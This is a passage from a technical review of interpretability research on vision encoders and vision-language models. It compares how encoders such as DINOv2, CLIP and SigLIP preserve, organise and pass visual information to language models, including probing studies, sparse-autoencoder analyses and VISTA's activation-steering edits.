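They also rank a wider range of encoders and conclude that image-based objectives preserve more information. But this ranking doesn't separate the effect of the objective from that of resolution. DINOv2 ran at 518 pixels, Meta's segmentation encoder SAM at 1,024 and the CLIP models at 224, and the same study finds that higher resolution improves reconstruction.

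*PixRestore* (2026) compares four encoders of equal size in a system that repairs damaged photographs using visual cues from a frozen encoder. The rest of the system stayed fixed. With DINOv2, the repaired pictures scored 27.25 decibels on a standard measure of closeness to the original. MAE, SigLIP and CLIP scored 26.70, 26.66 and 26.61. The developers attribute DINOv2's lead to its training objective, and argue that matching captions discards much of the spatial detail. However, the encoders were pretrained on different images, and MAE, which was trained without captions, scored barely higher than the two encoders that learned from captions.

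Allakhverdov and colleagues also used their reconstructions to test edits. They swapped the red and blue channels of 1,024 photographs, recorded the encoder's vectors before and after, and solved for the single matrix Q that best maps the first set to the second. They restricted Q to rotations and reflections that, like the colour swap, undo themselves when applied twice. Applying Q to every patch vector of a new photograph and then reconstructing the image gave almost the same picture as swapping the channels directly. Colour is therefore easy to edit in these vectors, although the training objective doesn't explicitly require this. Another linear map changed the vectors of grey photographs so that the reconstructions had green grass and blue sky. This map fills in a thing's typical colour, and it works well only for things that have one. The channel-swapping examples come from SigLIP 2,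 so they can't show whether a different objective would have made colour harder to edit.

### Features that only some encoders have

The studies so far tested for features chosen in advance. SAEs can find features that nobody thought to test for, but these are hard to compare across encoders because separately trained SAEs produce unrelated lists of features. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by training one SAE on three encoders at once, DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. The SAE has separate input and output matrices for each encoder, but all three share one list of 6,144 features. At each training step, the SAE converts one encoder's vectors into feature activations and learns to reconstruct all three encoders' vectors from them.

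For each feature, Thasarathan and colleagues then calculated how evenly its activations were spread over the encoders. If pᵢ is the share that comes from encoder i, the measure is

−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) / log 3.

A feature's score is 1 when all three encoders activate it equally often, about 0.63 when two activate it equally often and the third never does, and 0 when only one ever does. More than 1,000 features scored close to 1, and another group clustered around 0.6. Very few scored below 0.2.

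Some of the few features that fired only for DINOv2 respond to lines converging towards a vanishing point, scenes tilted to the left or right, groups of objects at different depths, and the corners and top faces of boxes. Thasarathan and colleagues consider this natural for a network trained to give consistent outputs for different views of a scene. Features that fired only for SigLIP often respond to both a thing and its written form. One fires for star shapes and for the word "star" on a sign or bottle cap, and another for musical instruments and for printed notes. Such features are clearly useful for matching pictures with text, which SigLIP was trained to do.

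The three encoders processed the same ImageNet photographs on the same patch grid, after some interpolation for DINOv2, but their pretraining data differed. The evidence for encoder-specific features also consists of examples. Because a shared SAE has to reconstruct all three encoders' vectors, its training favours features that they have in common and probably misses many that they don't. SigLIP may well represent depth in a form that this dictionary did not pick out, and a depth probe on both encoders would test this more directly.

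Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, found an especially clear trace of language in CLIP. They arranged SAE features into a hierarchy by checking which general feature tends to be active whenever a more specific one is. Under one general feature they found swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. Swimming pools and billiard tables look very different, but the word "pool" appears in English captions for both. Suppressing this general feature to remove swimming pools could therefore affect billiards too.

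But their overall measurements point the other way. Grandien and colleagues trained six kinds of SAE on CLIP, DINOv2 and the image vectors inside Gemma 4, using the same photographs for each, and scored how sensible the resulting hierarchies were. The differences between kinds of SAE were largely the same for every encoder. They conclude that, if the vectors contain enough information, the main difficulties come from how the SAE is trained. The encoders differed in size as well as training data, which makes their agreement more notable. The encoder's training objective seems able to determine which things a feature groups together while having little influence on how well the features are organised.

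### Can people tell what the features respond to?

A feature is only useful to a researcher who can work out what it stands for. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public to interpret features from six encoders and compared the results. Two encoders were supervised, the small ViT-S and the base-sized ViT-B. The other four, CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, were base-sized.

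Earlier studies of this kind showed people images that strongly activate a unit and images that barely do, and asked which of two new images would activate it. Colin and colleagues found that people can often answer by elimination. Participants who saw uninformative images in place of the strongly activating ones still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another. An earlier study had ranked the first network as more interpretable, with 83% against 80%, but subtracting these baselines reverses the order.

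They therefore designed two tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating wrong options. First they trained an SAE on each encoder's final-layer patch vectors, with ten times as many features as the vectors have dimensions. They picked one photograph from each of 559 groups of ImageNet classes and took the three features that contributed most to classifying each one. This gave between 545 and 1,305 distinct features per encoder. To learn about a feature, participants saw an artificial image and nine real photographs that activate it strongly, with heat maps marking where it fires in the photographs.

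In the click task, participants saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to fire. The score depends on the percentile p of the clicked point in that photograph's heat map, compared with the percentile m of the map's average value:

- if p is below m, the score is 0.5 × p/m;
- otherwise it is 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m).

If a feature fires in one small spot, its average activation might lie at the 80th percentile. A click at the 90th percentile would then score 0.75, and a click at the 40th would score 0.25. A click on a point of average activation always scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance.

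In the description task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues scored each description for plausibility, using CLIP to compare the text with crops of the nine photographs, and for agreement with other people's descriptions of the same feature. About 440 people took part, and the analysis covers roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks. The table gives median scores for the two tasks, with click scores multiplied by 100. It also includes a second set of click scores, which Colin and colleagues calculated from the same clicks but with heat maps produced by a different method.

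| Encoder | Click score | Click score, other heat maps | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (labels) | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (labels) | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

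ViT-B beats every other base-sized encoder on both tasks. People were most confident about DINOv2's features but worst at predicting where those features fire. DINOv2 was the best encoder in the binding study, so its vectors evidently contain a lot of information about which patches belong together, but this does not make its individual features easy for people to follow.

The study uses the same photographs, kind of SAE and resolution throughout (apart from DINOv2's slightly smaller patches), and five of the six encoders are the same size. However, it does not control for pretraining data. Colin and colleagues argue that neither captions nor self-supervision alone can be the cause, because encoders of both types fall behind. They blame large-scale general pretraining, which could equally mean the much larger and more varied image collections. Encoder size also matters, since ViT-S and ViT-B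 were both trained on labels and are 5.7 points apart, nearly as much as the 6.3 points between ViT-B and CLIP.

### Why locality predicts the scores and accuracy does not

Colin and colleagues looked for properties of the encoders that would predict their scores, and found that performance on standard tasks did not. The correlation with the click score was −0.48 for ImageNet classification, −0.54 for labelling each region of a photograph and 0.12 for the binding test from Li and colleagues, none of them statistically significant. DINOv2 and SigLIP, for example, classify about as accurately as CLIP, but their click scores are more than 8 points lower.

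Across the six encoders, locality, the degree to which a feature fires in a confined part of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the click score and 0.99 with plausibility. Colin and colleagues measured locality with the Hoyer index, which is 0 when a heat map is uniform and 1 when all the activation is on a single pixel. If k out of n points are equally active and the rest are inactive, the index is (√n − √k)/(√n − 1). On a 14 by 14 grid, the index is 0.92 for a feature that fires equally on 4 patches and 0.54 for one that fires equally on 49.

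The likely reason is that focused features are easier for people to interpret. If a feature responds only to traffic lights, the heat maps highlight them, and people know what to name and where to click. If it responds to half the street, they have to guess what the road, the cars and the sky have in common. A classifier adds up evidence from the whole image, so a diffuse feature can be just as useful to it as a focused one.

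The scoring rule puts focused features at a small disadvantage. Someone who clicks at random scores 0.75 − 0.5m on average, which is 0.5 for a diffuse feature with m = 0.5 but only 0.3 for a focused one with m = 0.9. People must therefore have understood the focused features well enough to overcome this disadvantage.

DINOv3 is the main reason to think that developers can influence locality. It scores 8.6 points above DINOv2 on the click task, although both are self-supervised encoders of the same size. Colin and colleagues connect this to DINOv3's objective, which promotes local features through methods such as Gram anchoring, which protects the patch-level vectors. But DINOv3 was also trained on more than ten times as many images, and its patch size and position encoding are different. Colin and colleagues suggest training encoders for locality directly, which would be a much better test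 than comparing DINOv2 with DINOv3.

Encoders whose similarity measurements match people's judgments at a coarse level, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, also tended to have higher click scores. The correlation was 0.84 on one dataset and a non-significant 0.71 on another. Agreement with people's judgments on fine distinctions, such as between species of butterfly, did not predict the scores.

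### How much weight can the ranking bear?

All these correlations rest on six encoders. With so few, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.8 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real relationship. For instance, plausibility had a correlation of −0.77 with accuracy at labelling regions, which if anything suggests a trade-off between interpretability and capability rather than no relationship. Colin and colleagues also tested more than two dozen correlations in their main analysis, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the results for locality, which are strong and consistent, but locality may just accompany some other difference between the encoders. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate locality from coarse agreement with human judgments.

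The Hoyer index is also an incomplete measure of locality, because it measures how few points are active and ignores whether they are next to each other. Colin and colleagues tried a second measure that is sensitive to grouping, based on how well the heat maps compress. The results went in the same direction but were significant only for agreement between descriptions.

The choice of heat map matters more than Colin and colleagues suggest. With the alternative maps, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S drops below both CLIP and DINOv3. The two rankings correlate at 0.71, which is not significant for six encoders. SigLIP and DINOv2 rank lowest with either set of maps, so the finding that their features are hard to locate is more secure than the finding that supervised encoders are best. Other checks were more reassuring. When Colin and colleagues trained a second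 SAE on each encoder and kept only the features that appeared in both SAEs, no click score changed by more than 3.3 points.

They examined only the final layer, or the second-to-last layer for the supervised encoders. In the binding study, however, the best layer was 39% of the way through the supervised network and 78% of the way through DINOv2-Large. Features from the middle of DINOv2 might be more focused than those at the end, and many systems take their vectors from earlier layers.

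The most serious problem may be that the features were selected by their importance for ImageNet classification. A supervised encoder learns to recognise ImageNet classes, so the features that matter most for those classes are central to it, and many represent things that have everyday names. DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP were not trained for that task, and the features that happen to help with it may not be typical of them. The photographs used to train the SAEs and those used in the tasks also came from ImageNet. DINOv2's features for perspective and tilt would rarely qualify, because the slope of a street is little help in identifying the object in a picture. If they did qualify, they might do badly, since a tilt has no obvious place to click. Selecting features by their importance for estimating depth or for matching captions would show whether ViT-B keeps its lead. The ranking could also change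 once an encoder is connected to a language model. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares CLIP, DINOv2 and I-JEPA in that setting.

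## How much of an image survives the path into a language model?

A photograph passes through the encoder, the connector and then the language model. By the data processing inequality, no stage can add information about the photograph beyond what the prompt supplies. When a model answers wrongly, researchers can measure each stage separately to find out whether a stage lost the information or the language model received it but did not use it.

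### The encoder

In October 2026, researchers tested 16 vision-language models on pictures of small objects made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks. Two pictures show each object from opposite sides, and one task is to count its blocks of each colour. Thirty volunteers each did this for one object, and 28 got every count right, so the pictures evidently contain the answer. The best model got every count right for 7.2% of the objects.

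To find out whether the encoders were at fault, the researchers probed 14 of them with frozen weights. Ten came from the vision-language models in the test. The others were SigLIP 2, DINOv2, CLIP and Depth Anything V2, a DINOv2 encoder further trained to estimate depth. The researchers averaged each picture's patch vectors, trained simple probes on these averages for 100 objects, and compared the scores with those of probes trained on shuffled answers.

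Some 3D properties were easy to read. In six encoders reported in detail, the probes almost always detected whether an object had a column above a given height, and their estimates of the total number of blocks were clearly better than chance. But for the symmetry of the object's silhouette, most encoders scored no better than the shuffled answers, and no probe got all the colour counts right for more than 3.5% of the objects. The extra training in depth helped with only some properties. It raised the correlation between estimated and true block numbers from 0.53 to 0.65 but left symmetry unreadable.

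The encoders keep some information about the colour counts that the first probes missed. Those probes used only an average of the image patches, so a stronger probe was trained on 800 objects, using attention to pick out individual patches. It got every count right for 61.7% of the objects on the encoder of Qwen3.5-27B and 44.7% on that of Gemma 4 31B. The Qwen score was only 14.7% with 200 training objects, and it was still rising at 800. Another probe, which estimates the counts patch by patch and adds them up, reached 77.0% on Qwen's encoder but only 37.3% on Gemma's.

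So the first probes failed because of the averaging and the small training set. The researchers warn that a score near the shuffled level does not show that information is absent. They did not repeat the symmetry test with the stronger probes, so nobody knows yet whether the encoders discard symmetry or store it in a form that is hard to read.

### Does the connector lose anything?

The attention probe did slightly better after Qwen3.5's connector (65.0%) than before it (61.7%). The connector merges every four patch vectors into one, but the merged vectors are over four times as wide, so each picture ends up with more numbers than it had before.

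Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, reached a gloomier conclusion about three older models. Their first measure concerns an image's nearest neighbours, the images whose vectors lie closest to its own. For an image x, they find the k nearest neighbours before the connector and again after it, and calculate the share that stays the same:

R(x, k) = |N_before(x, k) ∩ N_after(x, k)| / k.

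The overlap is the share of an image's k nearest neighbours that stay the same, so if two of three stay the same, it is 0.67. Averaged over three large sets of images, with k set to 10, 50 and 100, the overlap did not exceed 0.62 for any model and was only around 0.1 for Qwen2.5-VL.

For the second measure, Li and colleagues trained a network f to rebuild each of the encoder's patch vectors v from the connector's output C, minimising ‖v − f(C)‖². A high remaining error at a patch suggests that the connector lost information there. The table also includes a search test on bird photographs, which measures how often a photograph's five nearest neighbours include another bird of the same species.

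| Model | Numbers per image, before → after connector (millions) | Neighbour overlap, bird photographs | Bird search, before → after | Rebuilding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.59 → 2.36 | 0.40 | 21.8% → 17.2% | 0.087 |
| Idefics2 | 0.66 → 0.26 | 0.39 | 30.8% → 25.3% | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.74 → 0.52 | 0.08 | 11.7% → 26.4% | 1.069 |

A connector can change which images are nearest neighbours without losing any information. Suppose three images have the vectors A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 2), so that A's nearest neighbour is B. Multiplying every first coordinate by 3 moves B to (3, 0) and makes C the nearest neighbour, but dividing by 3 restores the original vectors exactly. Conversely, if a street sign affects only one small coordinate, a connector that deletes that coordinate loses the sign completely but hardly changes the neighbours.

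The overlap therefore measures how much the connector rearranges the images, which is different from losing information. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, keeps almost none of its neighbours, yet its bird search more than doubles in accuracy. Li and colleagues suspect this is because Qwen's developers kept training the encoder together with the rest of the model, so the vectors did not have to be meaningful until after the connector. They acknowledge in a footnote that such changes could count as a "representational gap or discrepancy rather than true loss". Bird search gets worse for LLaVA and Idefics2, but this shows only that the species are harder to tell apart with one simple method, comparing distances.

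The rebuilding error comes closer to measuring loss, but it depends heavily on the network that does the rebuilding. Li and colleagues tried several networks for LLaVA, and on one set of photographs a simple three-layer network had an error of 0.050, while a somewhat larger transformer had an error of 0.237. They used transformers for both Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL, so this choice may explain part of the difference between the models in the table. They also rescaled the vectors first, using their mean and standard deviation. If the error is an average over the numbers in a vector, as its size suggests, a network that always guessed the average vector would score about 1. The network for Qwen did no better than that, so it probably failed to learn. Li and colleagues say that they can't separate loss in the connector from the limits of their networks.

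For the other two models, the error does seem to be informative, since captions were worse for the images with the worst rebuilding. Idefics2's captions scored 40.8 on a standard measure for the quarter of images with the highest error and 66.1 for the quarter with the lowest. LLaVA's wrong answers to questions went with errors in the patches that showed the answer, but not with errors elsewhere. For instance, when asked for the fifth number on an object, LLaVA answered 18 instead of 8, and patches showing the 8 were among the ten hardest to rebuild. But the correlations for individual images are weak (about −0.1 for LLaVA's captions and −0.2 for Idefics2's), and they may arise because cluttered or unusual pictures are hard for every part of the system. Judging by size alone, Idefics2 is the model where I would expect real loss, because its connector has to fit the image into 40% as many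 numbers.

### Information that arrives but goes unused

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested leading models of the time on seven very simple visual tasks, such as saying whether two circles overlap or how often two lines cross. Four commercial models averaged 58%. To locate the difficulty, the team trained linear probes on vectors from before and after the connector in two small open models. On the circles and the crossing lines, the probes were right at least 99.47% of the time. Those commercial models are long out of date, but the pattern persists in Qwen3.5-27B. In the block test, the attention probe recovered every colour count from that model's connector output for 65.0% of the objects, while the model itself answered correctly for 3.0%.

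These comparisons favor the probes, which were trained on hundreds or thousands of examples of the exact task, while the models had to answer without any. On the block test, training Qwen3.5's language model on the same 800 objects, with the encoder and connector frozen, raised its score from 3.0% to 68.6%. So the information did reach the language model, which could learn to use it but had not done so in its ordinary training.

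Even after retraining, the model used the information unevenly. The researchers asked it which colours were most common in each object, which can be worked out from the model's own counts. It was right 35.0% of the time when it worked from the pictures. When the researchers typed its counts into the prompt, it was right 74.2% of the time.

*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to the image after the connector. Each attention layer computes two vectors for every position, a key and a value. The keys determine how much each earlier position contributes to a later one, and the values are what it contributes. Since the image usually comes before the question, its keys and values are the same whatever the user asks.

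The team tested the values on six tasks, including outlining objects and finding the same point on two different animals or vehicles. In LLaVA-OneVision 7B, the best values beat the connector's output on all six, scoring 46.1 against 36.9 for matching points. The layers cannot have added information about the photograph, so they must have made the existing information easier to read. Some of the advantage may come from selection, because Liu and colleagues picked the best result from all layers and attention heads. For outlining, quality rose until about the middle of the model and then fell steeply, so a researcher who examined only the late layers would underestimate what the model had available.

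They also compared these vectors with the output of the original SigLIP encoder, before LLaVA-OneVision's developers fine-tuned it. The original did better than the connector's output on all six tasks. On three of them it also beat the best values, by 0.4 to 4.5 points. Fine-tuning an encoder for a language model can apparently make some spatial detail harder to read, although this comparison doesn't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the connector.

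Liu and colleagues then checked, question by question, whether the model's answer agreed with what a simple comparison of its image values would give:

| Task | Model right | Values right | Values right, model wrong | Model right, values wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching points | 36.0% | 41.0% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Matching art styles | 53.8% | 81.1% | 33.3% | 6.0% |
| Judging visual similarity | 79.3% | 91.1% | 18.5% | 6.7% |

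This comparison is fairer than one with a trained probe because it only measures how similar the vectors are. The art-style questions have two options, so the model did barely better than chance, even though comparing its own vectors gives the right answer most of the time. For matching points the gap is small, so most of the failures there must have some other cause.

Some of what the language model takes from the image makes its answers worse. Liu and colleagues found attention keys that are nearly identical for every image. When they stopped the text from attending to these keys in the last ten layers, the model's score rose from 78.1 to 81.2 on a test of whether it reports objects that aren't in the image.

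### Things without names

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose in *VLMs Need Words* that models ignore some of the information they have because they convert what they see into words and then reason about the words, which works badly for anything that has no name. For example, most people can name a bicycle's pedal but not the joint between two particular tubes of its frame.

They divided about 23,000 point-matching questions by whether the point had a familiar name. Each question offers four options, and the probe simply picks the option whose vectors are most similar to those of the reference point. They made two further tests with more control over the images. One compares common shapes such as stars with random squiggles, and the other compares celebrities with invented faces. The results for Qwen3-VL 8B, taking the better of its answers with and without written reasoning, were:

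| What the model has to match | Model | Probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points with names | 65.3% | 68.6% | 3.3 |
| Points without names | 47.9% | 61.6% | 13.7 |
| Common shapes | 99.9% | 100% | 0.1 |
| Squiggles | 57.1% | 86.1% | 29.0 |
| Celebrities | 85.2% | 92.8% | 7.6 |
| Invented faces | 65.7% | 74.1% | 8.4 |

The probes also do worse on the nameless things, so these are partly harder to tell apart. The gap between probe and model is better evidence, and it is much larger for nameless points and squiggles, though hardly larger for faces. Most of the other models show the same pattern. The smallest InternVL3.5 model is an exception, with a larger gap for named points, but its direct answers are close to chance on both named and nameless points. Qwen3-VL 8B's score on squiggles fell from 57.1% to 37.7% when it reasoned in writing, apparently because it invented misleading descriptions.

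Shahgir and colleagues tested the explanation by teaching Qwen3-VL 2B a name for each squiggle, without training it to compare them. Its matching accuracy rose from 29.0% to 86.0% with ordinary words such as "cup" and "anchor", and to 62.8% with random strings of characters. But the model didn't need names. When the team trained it directly on matching squiggles, it reached 98.7% on new ones and 90.5% on fairly complex mazes, which this training had not included. A model can thus learn to compare shapes visually if it is trained to do so.

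Names can't be the whole explanation, however. Every colour in the block test has a name, yet Qwen3.5-27B counted the same blocks much more accurately (52.4% instead of 3.0%) when the researchers laid them out as flat, separate tiles. The tiles differ from the solid objects in several ways (for example, no block hides another, and there are no two views to combine). The test doesn't show which of these differences caused the trouble, and a lack of names doesn't obviously explain any of them.

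### Can a language model make up for a weak encoder?

Language models can also repair bad visual information, which is surprising if they neglect good information. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, using parts of animals and people. A few patches of fur may be hard to identify as an ear without information from the rest of the cat. The team tested several models with CLIP encoders on 2,840 such parts in 567 photographs. At each layer of the language model, they used the logit lens to see how high the part's name ranked among all words in the vocabulary.

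They then cut the part off from its surroundings by blocking attention between its patches and the rest of the image. They did this in the encoder alone, in the language model alone, or in both:

- With the block in the language model alone, the part's name ranked almost as high as normal. The encoder had already put most of the necessary context into the part's own patches.
- With the block in both, the name fell a long way down the list.
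- With the block in the encoder alone, most of the damage disappeared as the image passed through the language model, especially in the largest model, LLaVA 13B.

The contrast between the last two cases is the evidence for compensation, because the encoder is equally damaged in both and only the language model's attention differs. Blocking more encoder layers also delayed the repair, so the part's name rose later in the language model.

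Blocking only the last 6 of the encoder's 24 layers had almost no lasting effect on LLaVA 13B, but blocking more left a gap that the language model couldn't close. Takishita and colleagues attribute this gap to the loss of low-level visual processing in the first six layers. A loss of processing in the middle layers fits their results better, because blocking the first six layers made almost no further difference once the last 18 were blocked.

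At the position of the ear, the language model supplied from context what the encoder would normally have put there, rather than recovering lost information. It could do this because the block removed nothing from the image as a whole. The cat's eyes, nose and whiskers were still in the other patches, and the language model could combine them with the isolated fur.

Part of this context may be knowledge of what cats usually look like. Takishita and colleagues excluded photographs in which the model could name the animal with the whole animal hidden, but they did not test whether it could guess a hidden part from the rest of the animal. Photographs of animals with a missing or unusual part would help to show whether the model sees a part or guesses it. Guessing alone can produce many correct answers. In the block test, three models that were given no pictures answered 3 to every question about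 the number of visible floors in an object, and were right 43% of the time.

A word read from a patch inside the language model may therefore describe the patch's surroundings. A researcher who reads "ear" from a patch there cannot assume that the encoder had marked that patch as an ear.

### Models without a separate encoder

*The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares how much of an image's structure can be rebuilt from the internal states of models with and without a separate encoder. The measure is the correlation between the edges in the rebuilt and original images. It was 0.31 for Gemma 4 and 0.65 for Fuyu, which have no separate encoder, and ranged from about 0.001 to 0.11 for Qwen3-VL and InternVL, which do. The number of values per image does not explain the difference, since InternVL has at least as many as the models without an encoder.

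Zhou and colleagues conclude that an encoder replaces local detail with meaning. Some loss of detail is plausible, but their lowest figures probably exaggerate it. Qwen3-VL's encoder descends from SigLIP 2, and Allakhverdov and colleagues rebuilt recognisable photographs from SigLIP 2's vectors after training on 115,000 images, whereas Zhou and colleagues trained on only 128. As with the coloured blocks, much of the detail that seems missing after so little training may still be present but harder to read.

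## Does the image encoder decide what can be located and edited inside the language model?

The image encoder has a large influence on whether a researcher can find which visual tokens inside a language model carry a particular object, and whether they can change that object without disturbing the rest of the scene. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026) introduces VISTA, a method for doing both. Replacing one encoder with another raised VISTA's localization score from 0.20 to 0.93. But with the original encoder, a different language model raised the score to 0.64, and edits mostly failed with every encoder until the team changed how it trained the connector.

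### Reading image patches with a text dictionary

The features of an SAE trained on an image encoder are hard to name, since one that fires on dogs could stand for dogs in general, one breed or an action. Some language models already have SAEs with labeled features. Training Google's collection for Gemma 2 took about a fifth as much compute as training GPT-3, so few groups could make a new one for images. VISTA keeps the text SAE unchanged and trains the connector to produce vectors that this SAE can break down into its existing features.

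The encoder turns each photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patch vectors. Both the encoder and the language model stay frozen, and training changes only the connector, a single matrix. To the usual loss for predicting the words of a caption or answer, VISTA adds a second one,

L_SAE = average over layers of ‖SAE(v) − v‖²,

where v is a visual token's vector at one of the language model's first five layers and SAE(v) is the text SAE's reconstruction of it. The SAE learned only from text, so it can rebuild v accurately only if v resembles the vectors that text produces.

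With the added loss, visual tokens resembled text from the first layer in both Gemma 2 and LLaMA-3.1-8B. Without it, they resembled text only in the last layers of Gemma 2 and never in LLaMA-3.1-8B. To check the labels, the team took the three most active features at each layer and had another model judge whether at least one label described something in the image. With DINOv2 and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the added loss roughly tripled the share of matches. The match rate was nearly as high for sketches, paintings and clip art (0.58) as for photographs (0.63), although the connector had been trained mostly on photographs.

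### Where does a concept peak?

A match shows only that the label fits something in the picture. To test whether it also fits the right place, the team used 380 photographs from COCO and recorded the patch where each of the most active features peaked. A language model discarded features whose labels did not name an object in the photograph. The localization score is the share of the remaining features whose peak lies inside the hand-drawn box around that object. A "cat" feature counts as a hit if it peaks on the cat's ear, but not if it peaks on a cushion outside the box.

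With Gemma-2-2B, DINOv2 scored 0.927, I-JEPA 0.702 and CLIP 0.201. All three encoders had the same input size and patch grid, which avoids the tiling problem in the binding study. But I-JEPA is larger than the other two, and the encoders were trained on different images.

The team attributes the ranking to the encoders' pretraining objectives. DINOv2 learns to match partial views with the whole picture, which should encourage it to keep each patch's own content. I-JEPA predicts hidden regions from their surroundings, which may blend neighbouring patches slightly. CLIP compares only a summary of the whole image with a caption, so the team suggests that it discards spatial detail.

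Results with other language models cast doubt on the explanation for CLIP. CLIP scored 0.261 with LLaMA-3.1-8B but 0.642 with Gemma-2-9B, while DINOv2 stayed above 0.91 with both. The encoder was frozen, so CLIP produced the same vectors for a given photograph whichever language model was used. If Gemma-2-9B puts "cat" in the right place, CLIP's output must have contained information about where the cat was. CLIP trails DINOv2 by 73 points with the smaller Gemma but by 28 with the larger, so most of the original gap probably does not come from information that CLIP discarded. The team suggests that the language model's size plays a part, but LLaMA is almost as large as Gemma-2-9B and improves CLIP's score very little.

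The comparison between language models is also imperfect, because each has its own SAE and labels, so different concepts pass the filter. The score also has no stated chance level. If a box covers a fifth of the picture, a randomly chosen patch would land in it 20% of the time, so CLIP's score of 0.201 may be no better than chance.

### Changing one object

VISTA edits an object by activation steering with the directions d of SAE features, but only at the visual tokens inside the object's box. The team subtracts the object's own direction to remove it, or adds the direction of something else to replace it:

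removal: v′ = v − βd_old; replacement: v′ = v + αd_new.

Both multipliers were 10, and the team made the edits in the first two or three layers. In one example, adding "dog" to the patches that showed a cat changed the model's description from a cat on a couch to a dog on a couch, and the description still included the pillow.

The main test used 100 photographs in which the object filled between 2% and 30% of the picture. Another language model scored each new description 0 if the edit failed, 1 if it worked but the description contained invented details, and 2 if it worked without invented details. With DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, VISTA averaged 1.43 for removal and 1.46 for replacement, which were 35% and 47% higher than the best earlier methods' scores of 1.06 and 0.99.

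For removal, nearly all of VISTA's gain over the earlier method is in cleanliness. VISTA failed on 4 photographs and the earlier method on 5, but VISTA's result was clean for 47, compared with 11 for the earlier method. After about half of VISTA's removals, the model also described details that weren't in the photograph. It described a person on the couch after the cat was removed, and a fish after a bird was removed from a branch. Subtracting a direction doesn't fill in the background, so the language model still has to generate a description from the altered vectors.

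Both earlier methods edit CLIP's own vectors, so these gains reflect changes in both method and encoder. VISTA with CLIP scored 0.40 for removal and 0.18 for replacement, well below the earlier methods. One of them, PatchSAE, replaced the object at least partly in 65 of the 100 photographs by editing selected CLIP patches. CLIP's patches therefore contain local information that can be edited, even though VISTA could rarely use it.

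The table gives VISTA's results for every combination of encoder and language model. The last column is accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. Arrows run from the score without the added loss to the score with it. The localization scores are for the models trained with the added loss.

| Encoder | Language model | Localization | Removal | Replacement | GQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
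| DINOv2 | Gemma-2-2B | 0.927 | 0.22 → 1.43 | 0.06 → 1.46 | 43.5% → 42.1% |
| DINOv2 | Gemma-2-9B | 0.918 | 0.22 → 1.46 | 0.04 → 1.49 | 47.4% → 47.3% |
| DINOv2 | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.913 | 0.00 → 1.29 | 0.02 → 1.56 | 41.0% → 51.6% |
| I-JEPA | Gemma-2-2B | 0.702 | 0.34 → 0.41 | 0.49 → 0.81 | 40.5% → 39.2% |
| I-JEPA | Gemma-2-9B | 0.717 | 0.27 → 0.43 | 0.13 → 0.91 | 44.9% → 42.4% |
| I-JEPA | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.770 | 0.10 → 0.73 | 0.04 → 1.08 | 39.6% → 44.5% |
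| CLIP | Gemma-2-2B | 0.201 | 0.46 → 0.40 | 0.38 → 0.18 | 43.0% → 41.0% |
| CLIP | Gemma-2-9B | 0.642 | 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.03 → 0.62 | 49.6% → 44.2% |
| CLIP | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.261 | 0.00 → 0.08 | 0.02 → 0.18 | 41.3% → 44.5% |

Without the added loss, DINOv2 did no better than the other encoders, and with Gemma-2-2B it did worse than both. Its advantage appeared only after the loss had trained the connector to produce vectors that the text SAE can reconstruct. Among the models trained with the loss, those with better localization also had more successful edits, with a rank correlation of about 0.93 across the nine rows for both kinds of edit. The nine rows share three encoders, so they are weaker evidence than nine independent models would be. Good localization did not guarantee successful edits, since CLIP with Gemma-2-9B scored 0.642 on localization but only 0.36 on removal.

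A likely reason for CLIP's failures is that the edit changes only the patches inside the box. The language model may take "cat" from a vector outside the box, which the edit doesn't change. In the examples the team shows, CLIP-based models often kept describing the original object. Editing every patch did change the answers, but the model then described people and objects that were not in the picture.

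The loss reduced the smaller Gemma's accuracy on GQA by one or two points with each encoder. The larger Gemma's accuracy fell 5.5 points with CLIP and barely changed with DINOv2, while LLaMA's improved with all three encoders. Results on other tests were more mixed. With I-JEPA and Gemma-2-2B, for instance, a visual perception score fell from 907 to 719. The method also requires training a new connector, which takes 200 to 290 GPU hours. The researcher then studies the retrained model, which may differ from the one people already use.

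### Better readings of the same vectors

Another possible explanation for the failures without the added loss is that the visual tokens were readable, but not with a text SAE or the logit lens.

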